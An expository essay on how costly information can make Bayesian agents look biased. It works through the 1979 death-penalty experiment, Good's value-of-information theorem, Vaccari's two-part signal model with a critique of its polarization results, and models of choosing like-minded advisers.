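# Costly Information and Apparent Bias: When Rational Agents Look Biased

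## Bayesian updating, the value of information, and what counts as a bias

Information is costly when a person must give up money, time or effort to get it. A rational person will often leave some of it unread, because she would give up more by reading it than she could gain. An observer who assumes that she took in everything available may then wrongly conclude that she is closed-minded. Economists have built models in which this happens. Psychologists have also collected decades of evidence that people do mishandle what they read, and it is not obvious how much of that evidence the models can explain.

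### An experiment on the death penalty

The best-known evidence comes from Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*. They surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates about capital punishment and picked 48 with firm, consistent views, 24 in favor and 24 against. All 48 read about two studies that the experimenters had invented, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other finding that it does not.

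Guess and Coppock (2020) describe the procedure in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash*. A student read a card with one study's result and rated, on a scale from −8 to 8, how far it had changed her mind. She then read a second card describing the study's method and what critics had said about it. She rated how well the researchers had done the work and how convincing it was, wrote a short essay explaining her answers, and rated her change of mind again. She then repeated these steps with the opposing study. The experimenters also varied which finding went with which research design, so a weaker design could not explain the ratings.

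Supporters of the death penalty rated the pro-deterrence study as better conducted than the anti-deterrence study by 3.1 points and more convincing by 3.2. Opponents favored the anti-deterrence study by 1.8 and 2.2 points on the same measures. After both groups had read the same mixed evidence, supporters reported having moved 1.5 points further toward capital punishment, and opponents 1.7 points further against it.

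After seeing only a study's result, both camps moved in the direction it pointed. Death penalty supporters who had just seen the result against deterrence reported a shift of 0.7 points away from their own side. The camps diverged only after reading the details and criticisms, when supporters reported that the study against deterrence had left them 0.7 points more in favor of the death penalty.

The polarization half of the 1979 result is less secure than its fame suggests. Guess and Coppock put 118 online participants through the same procedure and got the same pattern, with even larger self-reported shifts. But they fault the design, because everyone in 1979 read mixed evidence, which left no comparison group, and the students judged their own change of mind instead of stating their view before and after. When Guess and Coppock randomly gave people different amounts of evidence for and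 against, both camps moved toward the evidence. They add that no replication with before-and-after measures has found polarization. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, call polarization real but infrequent. Coppock (2019), in *Persuasion in Parallel*, describes the more usual outcome. Democrats and Republicans who read a newspaper piece by Senator Rand Paul in favor of a flat tax both became more favorable to the tax, by between half a point and a full point on a seven-point scale.

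The lopsided ratings have held up much better. Guess and Coppock reproduced them to within about half a point on average, and Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found substantial effects of the same kind with essays on two controversial issues. Ditto and colleagues (2018), in *At Least Bias is Bipartisan*, pooled the experiments on partisan bias, the tendency to judge information more favorably when it supports one's political side, and found an average correlation of 0.245, nearly the same for liberals as for conservatives. These findings are consistent with Coppock's if people can dislike a piece of evidence and still change their views in response to it.

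### Bayes' rule

Whether the students reasoned badly depends on how they should have reasoned. The usual standard is Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability about how evidence should change belief. Take a question with two possible answers, or states: the death penalty deters murder (A) or it does not (B). An agent's prior is the probability she gives A before she takes in a piece of evidence, and her posterior is the probability she gives it afterward. A signal is a piece of evidence whose chance of appearing depends on which state is true. In odds form the rule is

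$$\frac{P(A\mid s)}{P(B\mid s)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}\times\frac{P(s\mid A)}{P(s\mid B)}$$

The odds of A against B after the signal *s* equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of *s* under A divided by its probability under B.

Suppose a study gets the right answer 80% of the time, whichever state is true. A result in favor of A is four times as probable under A as under B, so it multiplies the odds of A by 4. An agent with a prior of 0.7 on A has odds of 7 to 3. A favorable result raises her odds to 28 to 3, a probability of about 0.90. An unfavorable result divides her odds by 4, which leaves 7 to 12, a probability of about 0.37.

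Two equally reliable studies with opposite results cancel out, which suggests that neither camp in 1979 should have changed its views. But Bayes' rule doesn't require an agent to trust both studies equally. Someone with good grounds for thinking that the death penalty deters has some reason to suspect a study that finds otherwise, just as a cook whose thermometer shows water boiling at 70 degrees has reason to suspect the thermometer. So the lopsided ratings don't show bias by themselves. However, an agent who distrusts a study completely gives it a likelihood ratio of 1 and ignores it, and no amount of distrust turns it into evidence for her own side. The supporters who reported moving *toward* the death penalty after a study against it are therefore harder to excuse, if they did move.

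People whose beliefs move further apart after seeing the same evidence may still be rational. Benoît and Dubra (2019) point out in *Apparent Bias* that it can mean different things to people who disagree about some side question. They discuss a 1991 experiment in which the psychologist Scott Plous gave supporters and opponents of nuclear deterrence the same article about a false alarm. The error put American forces on heightened alert for three minutes before officials caught it. Each side came away surer of its view. A reader who thinks safeguards matter most will notice that they worked, while one who cares about the primary system will notice that it failed. Suppose one reader thinks the story is twice as probable if deterrence is safe as if it is not, and the other thinks it is half as probable. If their prior probabilities that deterrence is safe are 0.6 and 0.4, Bayes' rule moves them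 to 0.75 and 0.25.

That explains how two readers can drift apart. Whole camps drift apart only if opinions on the side question correlate with opinions on the main one. Benoît and Dubra argue that these opinions will correlate when people formed their original views on the same kind of evidence. For example, people who trust safeguards favored deterrence because they had found earlier near misses reassuring. Benoît and Dubra expect no systematic polarization when the evidence is unfamiliar, so their explanation does not cover every case.

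Baliga and colleagues proved in 2013 that two Bayesians who see the same signal cannot update in opposite directions if no side question affects how they read it. If the beliefs of two such people do move in opposite directions, they must have taken in different information. Models of costly information build on this possibility, which arises because the same evidence can be worth more to one person than to another.

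### What a piece of evidence is worth

The value of information is the increase in an agent's expected payoff from seeing a signal before she acts, not counting the signal's cost. Suppose she has to guess the state, and she earns 1 if she is correct and nothing if she is wrong. Before guessing, she can look at the signal that is right 80% of the time.

| Prior for A | Posterior if the signal favors A | Posterior if it favors B | Expected payoff without the signal | Expected payoff with it | Value of the signal |
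|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 0.7 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

With a prior of 0.7, she would guess A without the signal and be right 70% of the time. If she looks, she follows the signal, because a result favoring B lowers her probability of A below one half. She is then right 80% of the time, so the signal is worth 0.1. With a prior of 0.9, a result favoring B lowers her probability of A only to 0.69, so she guesses A whatever the signal shows, and it is worth nothing to her.

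Vaccari (2024), in *Belief patterns with information processing*, makes the same point about voters. A party's staunch supporters gain little from studying its opponents' platform, while undecided voters gain a lot. This measure of the value of information counts only payoffs from decisions, so someone who wants accurate beliefs for their own sake would still care about the difference between 0.9 and 0.69.

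### Free evidence and evidence with a price

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free evidence never lowers an agent's expected payoff. The proof is short. For each act *j* and each result *k* that the signal might give, let *f(j,k)* be the probability of that result times the expected payoff of that act when the result comes up. An agent who looks can pick the best act separately for each result. An agent who does not look must pick one act to cover all of them. She can do no better, since

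$$\sum_k \max_j f(j,k)\;\ge\;\max_j \sum_k f(j,k)$$

In the example with a prior of 0.7, guessing A earns 0.56 from the cases where the signal favors A and 0.14 from the cases where it favors B. Guessing B earns 0.06 and 0.24 from the same cases. Looking at the signal first therefore earns 0.56 + 0.24 = 0.80, while the best single guess, A, earns 0.70. The two values are equal only when one act is best after every result, as with the prior of 0.9.

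In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms states the proof's assumptions. Looking must not change the thing observed, which rules out checking that a match is dry by lighting it. The agent must also expect to update by Bayes' rule and then choose the best act. Someone who expects to mishandle the evidence has no guarantee that seeing it will help.

Good was answering an old puzzle about why an agent should use all the evidence she has. He treated the evidence she already possesses as a kind of record, so that consulting it is an observation like any other. As Torsell (2024) recounts in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Good took his theorem to justify consulting the record "provided that the cost is negligible". (Torsell also traces earlier versions of the argument to Frank Ramsey, to Hosiasson in 1931 and to Leonard Savage in 1954.) An agent with a report on her shelf still has to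 read and understand it, and once that processing cost is more than trivial, the theorem no longer settles whether she should.

If the signal in the table costs 0.05, the agents at 0.5 and 0.7 buy it and the agent at 0.9 does not. If it costs 0.15, only the agent at 0.5 buys it. The agents all face the same evidence at the same price, and all maximize expected payoff, but they take in different amounts of evidence because they began with different opinions.

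Economists had the idea of an optimal amount of ignorance before Good wrote. Downs (1957), in *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy*, noted that voters must use scarce resources to obtain and assimilate information, and listed "rational ignorance" among the consequences. Downs gave the reason in the book that followed, *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957): a single vote is "lost in a sea of other votes" and so rarely decides the outcome that a voter's signal is worth almost nothing to her.

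In *The Economics of Information*, Stigler (1961) applied the same reasoning to shoppers. Suppose half the sellers of a good charge $2 and half charge $3. A buyer who asks one seller expects to pay $2.50. If she asks two, the expected lowest price falls to $2.25, and if she asks three, it falls to $2.125. If each extra inquiry costs her 20 cents, she should stop at two and accept that she may miss a lower price. Stigler compared ignorance to subzero weather, because people can spend enough to make the cold bearable, but shutting it out entirely would be "wholly uneconomic". Rational inattention is a later theory in the same line of thought, in which an agent also chooses what to attend to and how precisely.

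### What counts as a bias

A bias is a systematic departure from a benchmark, so a reader who misjudges studies at random, in both directions, is careless but not biased. When information is costly, the benchmark can be Bayes' rule applied either to the evidence the agent took in or to all the evidence available to her. The agent with a prior of 0.9 who leaves a contrary study unread stays at 0.9, which is correct by the first benchmark but too high by the second, which would put her at 0.69.

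It also matters whether a departure happens in searching for information or in interpreting it. New World Encyclopedia's *Confirmation bias* gives a typical definition, which covers both. Biased search means making a lopsided choice of what to look at, and biased interpretation means giving evidence the wrong weight after looking at it. The cost of information bears directly on search, but it is much less clear that it can excuse misinterpreting evidence a person has already seen.

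The 1979 students had no choice of sources, but their lopsided ratings may still reflect selective search rather than interpretation alone. In *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, Edwards and Smith (1996) had 54 people judge short arguments on both sides of seven issues, including the death penalty and parental consent for abortion, while a computer timed their reading. People spent longer on arguments that contradicted their views, produced more refutations of them, and judged them weaker. Edwards and Smith explain the extra time as a deliberate search of memory for material to undermine the argument. If they are right, readers can search selectively even when they can't choose what to read, and the effort this takes could also affect how they search.

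Researchers have named several patterns of this kind:

- Confirmation bias is searching for evidence, or interpreting it, in ways that favor what one already believes.
- Biased assimilation is rating evidence as stronger when it agrees with one's view than when it does not.
- Disconfirmation is scrutinizing evidence against one's view more closely than evidence for it.
- A confirmatory belief pattern occurs when an agent's confidence in her prior view rises although the whole of the available evidence should lower it.
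- Underreaction is moving one's belief in the right direction but less far than the whole of the evidence warrants.
- Belief polarization occurs when two people with access to the same evidence move in opposite directions and end further apart.

Confirmation bias, biased assimilation and disconfirmation describe how people handle evidence, while a confirmatory pattern, underreaction and polarization describe where their beliefs end up. A researcher can observe the last three without knowing what anyone read or how carefully.

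## Choosing how closely to look at evidence

People often see part of a piece of evidence without effort. A newspaper reader, for example, sees the headline and then decides whether to spend ten minutes reading the article. Vaccari models this decision with agents who reason correctly and still produce confirmatory patterns, underreaction and polarization.

### The model

The agent has to guess which of two states, A or B, is true. Her prior probability for A is *p*. A signal has two parts, each of which favors either A or B. She sees the first part for free, and seeing the second costs her *c*, which may be money, time or mental effort. Whichever state is true, the free part is right with probability θ₁ and the costly part with probability θ₂, both above one half, and their errors are independent. The agent knows all these numbers in advance.

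After seeing the free part, she updates to an interim belief, which is her probability for A when she decides whether to read on. If she reads on, she updates again. Then she guesses. A correct guess earns her ΔU more than a wrong one, and she loses *c* if she read the second part.

The free part matters because someone has to see part of the evidence to be moved the wrong way by it. With a single costly signal, some people would still read it and others wouldn't, but anyone who skipped it would stay at her prior. Her confidence couldn't rise when it should fall, and she couldn't move in the opposite direction from someone who read it.

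### Two agents and one signal

In Vaccari's worked example, the free part is right 3/5 of the time and the costly part 4/5 of the time. Reading the costly part costs 0.1, and a correct guess pays 1. One agent, High, has a prior of 0.7 for A, and the other, Low, has a prior of 0.3. Suppose the free part favors A and the costly part, which neither has read yet, favors B.

A free part favoring A is 1.5 times as probable under A as under B (0.6 against 0.4), so it multiplies each agent's odds on A by 1.5. High's odds rise from 7:3 to 10.5:3, an interim belief of 0.78. Low's rise from 3:7 to 4.5:7, an interim belief of 0.39. Both agents move toward A, and the gap between their beliefs shrinks slightly.

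If High stops now, she guesses A and expects to be right 78% of the time. If she reads on and the costly part favors A, her belief in A rises to 0.93 and she still guesses A. If it favors B, her belief in A falls to 0.47 and she guesses B instead, which makes her right 53% of the time rather than 47%, a gain of 0.067. She thinks this will happen one time in three, so reading on is worth about 0.02 to her. It costs 0.1, so she stops.

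If Low stopped here, she would guess B and expect to be right 61% of the time. If she reads the costly part and it favors A, her probability for A will rise to 0.72 and she will switch to A, which makes her right 72% of the time instead of 28%. She thinks this will happen with probability 0.43, so reading on raises her expected chance of being right by 0.43 × 0.44, or about 0.19. She reads it, finds that it favors B, and lowers her probability for A to 0.14.

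High has ended at 0.78 and Low at 0.14. They had the same evidence available but moved in opposite directions, which widened the gap between them from 0.40 to 0.64. If both had read everything, both would have moved toward B, ending at 0.47 and 0.14, and the gap would have narrowed to 0.33.

The same calculation for all four possible signals gives these final beliefs in A:

| Free part favors | Costly part favors | High's final belief | High's belief on all the evidence | Low's final belief | Low's belief on all the evidence |
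|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0.78 (stops) | 0.93 | 0.72 (reads on) | 0.72 |
| A | B | 0.78 (stops) | 0.47 | 0.14 (reads on) | 0.14 |
| B | A | 0.86 (reads on) | 0.86 | 0.22 (stops) | 0.53 |
| B | B | 0.28 (reads on) | 0.28 | 0.22 (stops) | 0.07 |

When the two parts agree, High and Low end up with almost the same belief. When the parts conflict, their beliefs end up far apart, and the one who stopped looking is surer of her original view, although the full evidence should have made her less sure.

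### Who reads on

Vaccari gives eight formulas for the most an agent would pay to read the costly part, one for each combination of free result and range of priors. They all reduce to a single expression in the interim belief, *q*:

$$\text{willingness to pay}=\Delta U\times\max\{0,\;\theta_2-\max(q,\,1-q)\}$$

An agent who stops is right with probability *q* or 1 − *q*, whichever is larger. An agent who reads on and follows the costly part is right with probability θ₂. Reading on improves her chances by the difference, and multiplying that difference by ΔU gives the expected gain in payoff. After a free part favoring A, the improvement is 0.80 − 0.78 = 0.02 for High and 0.80 − 0.61 = 0.19 for Low.

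The expression is zero once the agent's confidence in her guess exceeds the accuracy of the costly part, because no result could then change her guess. In the example, nobody with a prior above 0.86 or below 0.14 would accept any cost, however small, to read the costly part. Raising the stakes doesn't change that, because ΔU is multiplied by zero. These people would read the costly part only if it were more accurate.

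Willingness to pay is highest when the agent's interim belief is exactly one half, because she would otherwise be guessing. It then equals ΔU(θ₂ − ½), or 0.3 in the example. The agent who will pay the most is therefore one with a mild prior opinion that the free part has cancelled. An agent with a prior of 0.6 who sees a free part favoring B moves to 0.5 and will pay 0.3. An agent with a prior of 0.5 moves to 0.6 or 0.4 after the free part and will pay only 0.2.

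The peak sits at one half because both correct guesses pay the same. More generally it sits wherever the agent is indifferent between her options. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025) models voters who each have their own threshold, λ. Voting for a proposal pays a voter *p* − λ on average and voting against it pays nothing, so a voter whose threshold equals *p* doesn't mind which way she votes, and information is worth more to voters near that point. When preferences polarize, fewer voters are near it, and a randomly chosen voter invests less in information. (There is a partial offset. Once others investigate less, each voter's own effort matters more, so a voter for whom information has a given value invests more than before.)

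At a cost of 0.1, agents in Vaccari's example read on whenever their interim belief lies between 0.3 and 0.7. Working back to priors gives five groups:

| Prior for A | If the free part favors A | If the free part favors B |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.22 | stops | stops |
| 0.22 to 0.39 | reads on | stops |
| 0.39 to 0.61 | reads on | reads on |
| 0.61 to 0.78 | stops | reads on |
| Above 0.78 | stops | stops |

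A higher cost shrinks the ranges in which people read, and above 0.3 nobody reads at all.

### Why disconfirmation and confirmatory patterns go together

High would pay up to 0.02 to read on after a free part that agrees with her and up to 0.19 after one that contradicts her, because agreement moves her belief away from one half and contradiction moves it closer. Vaccari calls this difference a tendency for disconfirmation and proves (Proposition 5) that every agent who would ever pay to read on has it, unless her prior is exactly one half. An agent exhibits disconfirmation, meaning that she actually reads on after contradiction and stops after agreement, if and only if the cost lies between the two amounts she would pay, which for High are 0.02 and 0.19.

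Proposition 6 gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a confirmatory belief pattern: the costly part of the evidence must be more accurate than the free part, the free part must agree with the agent's prior view while the costly part contradicts it, and the cost must exceed what she would pay after seeing the free result. In the mirror image, which Vaccari calls a disproving pattern, the free part contradicts the agent's view, the unread costly part supports it, and her confidence falls although the evidence as a whole should raise it.

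For High, the cost determines which patterns can appear:

| Cost of reading on | After a free part favoring A | After a free part favoring B | Possible patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.02 | reads on | reads on | neither |
| 0.02 to 0.19 | stops | reads on | confirmatory only |
| Above 0.19 | stops | stops | confirmatory and disproving |

In the middle row, High stops reading only when the free part agrees with her view. When it doesn't, she reads the rest, so she never misses evidence that would have countered an unfavorable first impression. This is why disconfirmation and confirmatory patterns tend to occur together. By her own estimate, High has an 18% chance of showing a confirmatory pattern and no chance of showing a disproving pattern.

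At a higher cost the asymmetry disappears. If reading on cost 0.25, High would stop at 0.61 after a free part favoring B, and she would miss a costly part favoring A that would have taken her to 0.86. The asymmetry is also absent for agents with extreme priors, whatever the cost. Someone with a prior of 0.9 never reads on, and she expects to show a disproving pattern 30% of the time and a confirmatory one only 14% of the time, because she thinks A is probably true and the more accurate part will probably favor it. The model therefore predicts a one-sided tendency to confirm only among people with moderate opinions.

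The model explains only part of the disconfirmation that psychologists have measured. It predicts the longer reading times that Edwards and Smith recorded for contrary arguments, but not the extra refutations or the lower ratings, because agents in the model scrutinize evidence without favoring either side. When High reads on after a free part favoring B, she thinks there is a 43% chance that the costly part will also favor B and leave her at 0.28, on the other side of the question. She looks harder at contrary evidence because it might change her mind. Someone looking for flaws would also read longer, so reading times alone can't distinguish the two motives.

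### Underreaction and overreaction

An agent who reads the whole signal updates on all of it by Bayes' rule, so she can underreact or overreact only if she stops early. By Proposition 7, she underreacts if and only if she stops early and the two parts of the signal agree. High underreacts when both parts favor A, because she stays at 0.78 and the whole signal would have moved her to 0.93.

High does not underreact when both parts favor B, because she reads on and her belief drops to 0.28. So at a cost of 0.1 she underreacts to evidence for her own view and reacts in full to evidence against it, the reverse of what most people would expect from someone closed-minded. An experimenter could look for this pattern in people who pay for their information.

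Overreaction can occur only when the two parts conflict and the free part is more accurate. If the accuracies in the example are swapped, the free part is right 4/5 of the time and the costly part 3/5. After a free part favoring A, High's belief in A is 0.90 and she stops. If the costly part favored B, seeing it would have lowered her belief to 0.86, so she has overreacted.

The swap also means that the evidence as a whole always points the same way as the free part. Nobody who stops early can then move in the wrong direction, so there are no confirmatory patterns and no polarization. No one with a prior between 0.27 and 0.73 gains anything from reading on, because her confidence after the free part exceeds the accuracy of the costly part. The only people who still read on have a fairly strong prior, between 0.73 and 0.86 or the equivalent on the other side, which the free part has just contradicted.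 Vaccari's account of confirmation and polarization therefore applies to evidence where a quick look is less reliable than a careful one. That condition seems to hold for headlines and articles, but less obviously for a published statistic and the commentary underneath it.

### When two people polarize

Two agents can polarize only if one reads on and the other stops, since otherwise they would take in the same evidence. The free and costly parts of the evidence must also conflict, and the costly part must be more accurate. The agent who stops then shifts their belief in the direction the free part supports, while the agent who reads on shifts in the direction the costly part supports.

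High and Low polarize at any reading cost between 0.02 and 0.19. Below that range both read everything, and above it neither does. Making evidence easier to read can therefore create or remove polarization, depending on the initial cost.

Polarization can occur even when both people start on the same side. Suppose one person has a prior of 0.55 on A and another has 0.7. If the free part favors A, the first reads on and the second stops. If the costly part then favors B, the first falls to 0.31 and the second rises to 0.78. Vaccari proves that for every prior strictly between 0 and 1, and every cost low enough that someone would read the costly part, there is another prior with which polarization can occur.

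Two people with opposite and extreme opinions, however, never polarize in this model. At priors of 0.9 and 0.1, both stop after the free part of the evidence and shift their beliefs in the direction it supports. This conflicts with experiments. In *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, Taber and Lodge (2006) had people read arguments for and against political positions. Participants argued against the contrary ones and accepted the supportive ones uncritically, and when they could choose their sources, they sought out confirming ones. Their attitudes polarized, especially among people with the strongest prior views and the most political sophistication. The strength of an attitude is not quite the same as a probability, and people with strong attitudes may enjoy an argument for its own sake. But an agent in the model who cares only about guessing right has no reason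 to spend effort on arguments that can't change her guess.

#### An error in the polarization result

Proposition 3 gives conditions that are meant to be both necessary and sufficient for polarization. The costly part must be more accurate than the free part, and the agent who reads on must be the one with the lower prior for A if the free part favors A, or the one with the higher prior if it favors B. These conditions are sufficient. If the free part favors A, and the agent with the lower prior reads on and learns that the costly part favors B, her belief in A falls while the other agent's rises, so the gap between them must widen.

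They are not necessary. Suppose the priors are 0.22 and 0.23 and the cost is 0.1. After a free part favoring A, the two interim beliefs are 0.297 and 0.309. Reading on is worth 0.097 to the first agent and 0.109 to the second, so only the second reads. If the costly part favors B, the first agent's belief ends at 0.30 and the second's at 0.10. Their beliefs have moved in opposite directions, and the gap has grown from 0.01 to 0.20. This is polarization by Vaccari's definition, although the agent who read on had the higher prior.

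Vaccari claims in Lemma 4 that beliefs cannot polarize by swapping places in this way, but the proof relies on an inequality that holds only if the two priors differ by more than 1, which is impossible for probabilities. Swapping places widens the gap only when the priors are close enough together. With priors of 0.1 and 0.5, the same evidence and cost lead to posteriors of 0.14 and 0.27, so the beliefs converge.

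Proposition 3 is still correct under a narrower definition of polarization that some writers use, which counts only cases where the higher belief rises and the lower one falls. Under the wider definition, the model produces more polarization than Vaccari allows for, some of it between people who began in almost perfect agreement.

#### How often it happens

Proposition 4 gives the probability, before anyone has seen the signal, that two such agents will polarize. If they polarize whenever the parts conflict, as High and Low do, this is the probability of a conflict. Vaccari computes it by multiplying the overall probability that the free part favors one state by the overall probability that the costly part favors the other. That would be correct if the parts were independent, but they are independent only given the state. Both tend to point to the truth, so they tend to agree. An agent with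 a prior of one half who sees a free part favoring A should expect the costly part to favor A with probability 0.56, but Vaccari's formula uses 0.5. The formula is also inconsistent with the belief updates elsewhere in the paper, which treat the parts as independent given the state.

The correct probability that High and Low polarize is 0.44. If A is true, the free part is right and the costly part wrong with probability 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, and the reverse happens with probability 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. If B is true, the same two products appear in the other order, so the total is the same. Vaccari's formula gives 0.49 with either agent's prior and 0.50 with a prior of one half.

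The paper's main conclusion survives, which is that polarization happens at most half the time. The probability of a conflict is

$$\theta_1+\theta_2-2\theta_1\theta_2=\tfrac12-2\left(\theta_1-\tfrac12\right)\left(\theta_2-\tfrac12\right)$$

Both accuracies are above one half, so this is always below one half. Polarization in the model always requires a conflict, even when beliefs swap places, so the bound covers those cases too.

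The probability of polarization gets close to one half only when the free part is almost uninformative. If the free part were right 51% of the time instead of 60%, High and Low could polarize with probability 0.49, but a free part favoring A would move High only from 0.70 to 0.71. The cost would also have to fall between 0.092 and 0.108 for one of them to read on and the other to stop.

Vaccari also concludes that observers with different priors will disagree about how likely polarization is. For High and Low, this conclusion comes from the faulty formula, since the correct probability is 0.44 whether A or B is true. The conclusion does hold for pairs who polarize after only one kind of conflict. The pair with priors of 0.55 and 0.7 polarize only if the free part favors A and the costly part favors B, because both read on after a free part favoring B. The probability of this is 0.12 if A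 is true and 0.32 if B is true, so an observer who believes B should expect polarization more often than one who believes A.

### When every piece of evidence has a price

Halpern and Pass had already derived polarization from a cost of reading in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (2011), without making any part of the evidence free to read. In their model, an agent chooses an algorithm, and her payoff depends on the algorithm's answer and on how much computing it took. In one example, an agent guesses a hidden bit, 0 or 1, from a sequence of independent clues. Each clue is right more than half the time, and each costs the same small amount to absorb. At some point another clue is worth less than it costs, so the agent ignores the rest. Psychologists call this a first-impressions bias, because early evidence counts and late evidence doesn't.

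Two agents with slightly different priors can then polarize on the same sequence of clues. Halpern and Pass describe this without numbers, so the numbers here are only an illustration. Suppose each clue is right 75% of the time, which multiplies or divides the odds by 3, and the cost of reading clues makes an agent stop once she is 90% sure. One agent starts with a probability of 0.6 that the answer is 0, and the other starts with 0.4. The first two clues favor 0 and the next four favor 1. After two clues, the first agent is 93% sure of 0 and stops. The second is only 86% sure, so she reads the other four and ends up 93% sure of 1. If the first agent had read all six, she would have been 86% sure of 1.

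The order of the clues matters here. If the four clues favoring 1 had come first, both agents would have stopped at 1 and agreed. In Vaccari's model the free part always comes first, so the agent's luck depends only on whether the parts conflict.

Halpern and Pass also distinguish the value of evidence from the value of making it easier to process. In their example, a safe with a 40-digit binary combination holds a secret number. Learning the first 20 digits of the combination doesn't change the probability of any secret number, so by the usual measure it has no value as information. But it cuts the number of combinations to try from 2⁴⁰ to 2²⁰, and people would pay a lot for it. Similarly, a clearer summary that cut High's cost of reading on from 0.1 to 0.02 would contain no new evidence about A or B, but it would change her final belief from 0.78 to 0.47 when the free part favors A and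 the costly part favors B.

### What the model assumes

Vaccari's agents differ only in their priors and face the same cost, payoffs and signal. Vaccari defends this partly because it matches laboratory experiments, which pay every participant on the same terms, and partly because it isolates the effect of prior opinion. Outside the laboratory, people also differ in what they have at stake, which can lead them to different beliefs even when they start with the same prior. Suppose two people both have a prior of 0.7 on A, and a correct guess is worth 1 to the first and 10 to the second. After a free part of the evidence favors A, reading the costly part is worth 0.02 to the first and 0.22 to the second. At a cost of 0.1, only the second reads it. If it favors B, the first ends with a belief of 0.78 in A and the second with 0.47.

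The agents also know the cost and the accuracy of the costly part before they read it. This assumption matters because a person deciding whether to read an article often can't tell how long it will take or how reliable it is, and she may judge its reliability by whether the headline agrees with her. Someone who underrates contrary sources would stop too early for a reason unrelated to cost, and her choices could look just like High's.

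The model has only two states, and each part of the signal is equally accurate in both. Vaccari acknowledges that some agents may get more value from a signal that is more accurate in one state, but argues that allowing this would complicate the analysis without adding much. The agent chooses how much of the signal to read but not what kind of source it comes from, whereas Calvert and Suen let agents choose their advisers.

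Finally, an agent in Vaccari's model reads a piece of evidence either fully or not at all. She can be wrong about evidence she hasn't read, but she never misinterprets what she has read. Rabin and Schrag's agents, by contrast, sometimes misread contrary evidence as support.

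## Choosing which source to consult

Vaccari's agents decide how closely to read evidence they already have, but people also decide whom to hear from. An agent who cares only about guessing right will sometimes read only newspapers that share her politics, even though this looks closed-minded.

### Why a like-minded adviser can be more useful

Suppose an agent believes A is true with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2. She earns 1 for a correct guess and can ask one adviser before she guesses. A neutral adviser is right 75% of the time, whichever state is true. If he says B, her belief in A falls to 0.57, and she still guesses A. Neither answer changes her guess, so his advice is worth nothing to her.

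A second adviser leans toward A. He says B in only half the cases where B is true, and in 5% of the cases where A is true. If he says B, her belief in A falls to 0.29 and she switches. She is right when A is true and he says A (0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76) or when B is true and he says B (0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10), so her accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.86.

An agent with a prior of one half would be right 72.5% of the time if she followed the second adviser and 75% of the time if she followed the neutral one. But because the second adviser rarely says B, it is stronger evidence when he does. He is ten times as likely to say B when B is true as when A is true, while the neutral adviser is three times as likely.

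The idea comes from *The value of biased information* (Calvert, 1985), which concerns political leaders and their advisers. Calvert assumed only that the leader maximizes expected utility and that both her knowledge and her advice are imperfect. Under reasonable conditions, she should then practice selective exposure, even if biased advice is no cheaper or more pleasant to hear. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied the argument to foreign policy, where an unexpected warning from a biased adviser can alert a leader to dangers that a neutral one could not. Newspaper readers seem to follow similar logic. Chiang and Knight (2011) found that endorsements of presidential candidates influence readers only when they go against the paper's usual leaning.

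Suen (2004), in *The Self-Perpetuation of Biased Beliefs*, put the argument in terms of thresholds. Someone with a strong prior needs strong evidence to change her mind, so an adviser who recommends the alternative on slight grounds is of little use to her. The advisers may all have the same information. Suppose they read the same study, which can come out four ways, and differ only in how much evidence they require before they say B:

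| Result of the study | Probability if A is true | Probability if B is true | Adviser leaning toward A | Neutral adviser | Adviser leaning toward B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly favors A | 0.50 | 0.05 | A | A | A |
| Weakly favors A | 0.25 | 0.20 | A | A | B |
| Weakly favors B | 0.20 | 0.25 | A | B | B |
| Strongly favors B | 0.05 | 0.50 | B | B | B |

These probabilities give the first two advisers the error rates above. If the agent with a prior of 0.8 read the study herself, she would guess B only after a strong result for B, since a weak one would lower her belief in A only to 0.76. She would be right 86% of the time, the same as with the like-minded adviser. He tells her only A or B, but he says B only after a strong result for B, which is when she would guess B herself. The neutral adviser says B after either a strong or a weak result for B, and she can't tell which it was.

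With these three advisers, an agent whose prior is between 0.56 and 0.91 does best with the one who leans toward A, and an agent whose prior is between 0.44 and 0.56 does best with the neutral one. If her prior is above 0.91, no adviser can change her guess.

An agent with a prior of 0.2 wants the adviser who leans toward B. When the study comes out weak, which happens 45% of the time in either state, each agent's adviser tells her she was right. The first agent's belief in A rises from 0.80 to 0.88, and the second's falls from 0.20 to 0.12. If both had heard both advisers, they would have learned that the result was weak, and neither would have changed her belief, because a weak result is equally probable under A and B. An outside observer who assumed they had heard both would see belief polarization.

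Suen adds that costly information can make such a bias permanent. Suppose each opinion costs 0.04, and the first agent has paid for one and heard A. Her belief in A is now 0.88, and a second opinion of the same kind, based on a new study, is worth only 0.014 to her, so she stops asking. If B is true, there is an even chance that she stops with this belief.

The preference for a like-minded source has limits. Montanari and Nunnari (2024), in *Audi Alteram Partem*, model two sources that lean opposite ways, and each is wrong only when the truth goes against its leaning. An agent with a prior *p* above one half for A, who can consult only one of them, should choose the source leaning toward B if

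$$b<\frac{1-p}{p}\,a$$

where *a* is the probability that the source leaning toward A misleads her when B is true, and *b* is the probability that the other misleads her when A is true. With a prior of 0.8, the opposing source must mislead less than a quarter as often. With a prior of 0.6, two thirds as often is enough.

Which source is better also depends on the kind of bias. Charness, Oprea and Yuksel (2018) distinguish sources that send false signals from sources that sometimes fail to send a signal. If sources never lie but tend to withhold news that goes against their bias, an agent who leans toward A does better to consult the source biased toward B. The agent would guess A anyway, so only news that B is true can improve the guess, and the source biased toward B withholds that news less often.

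### Search over time

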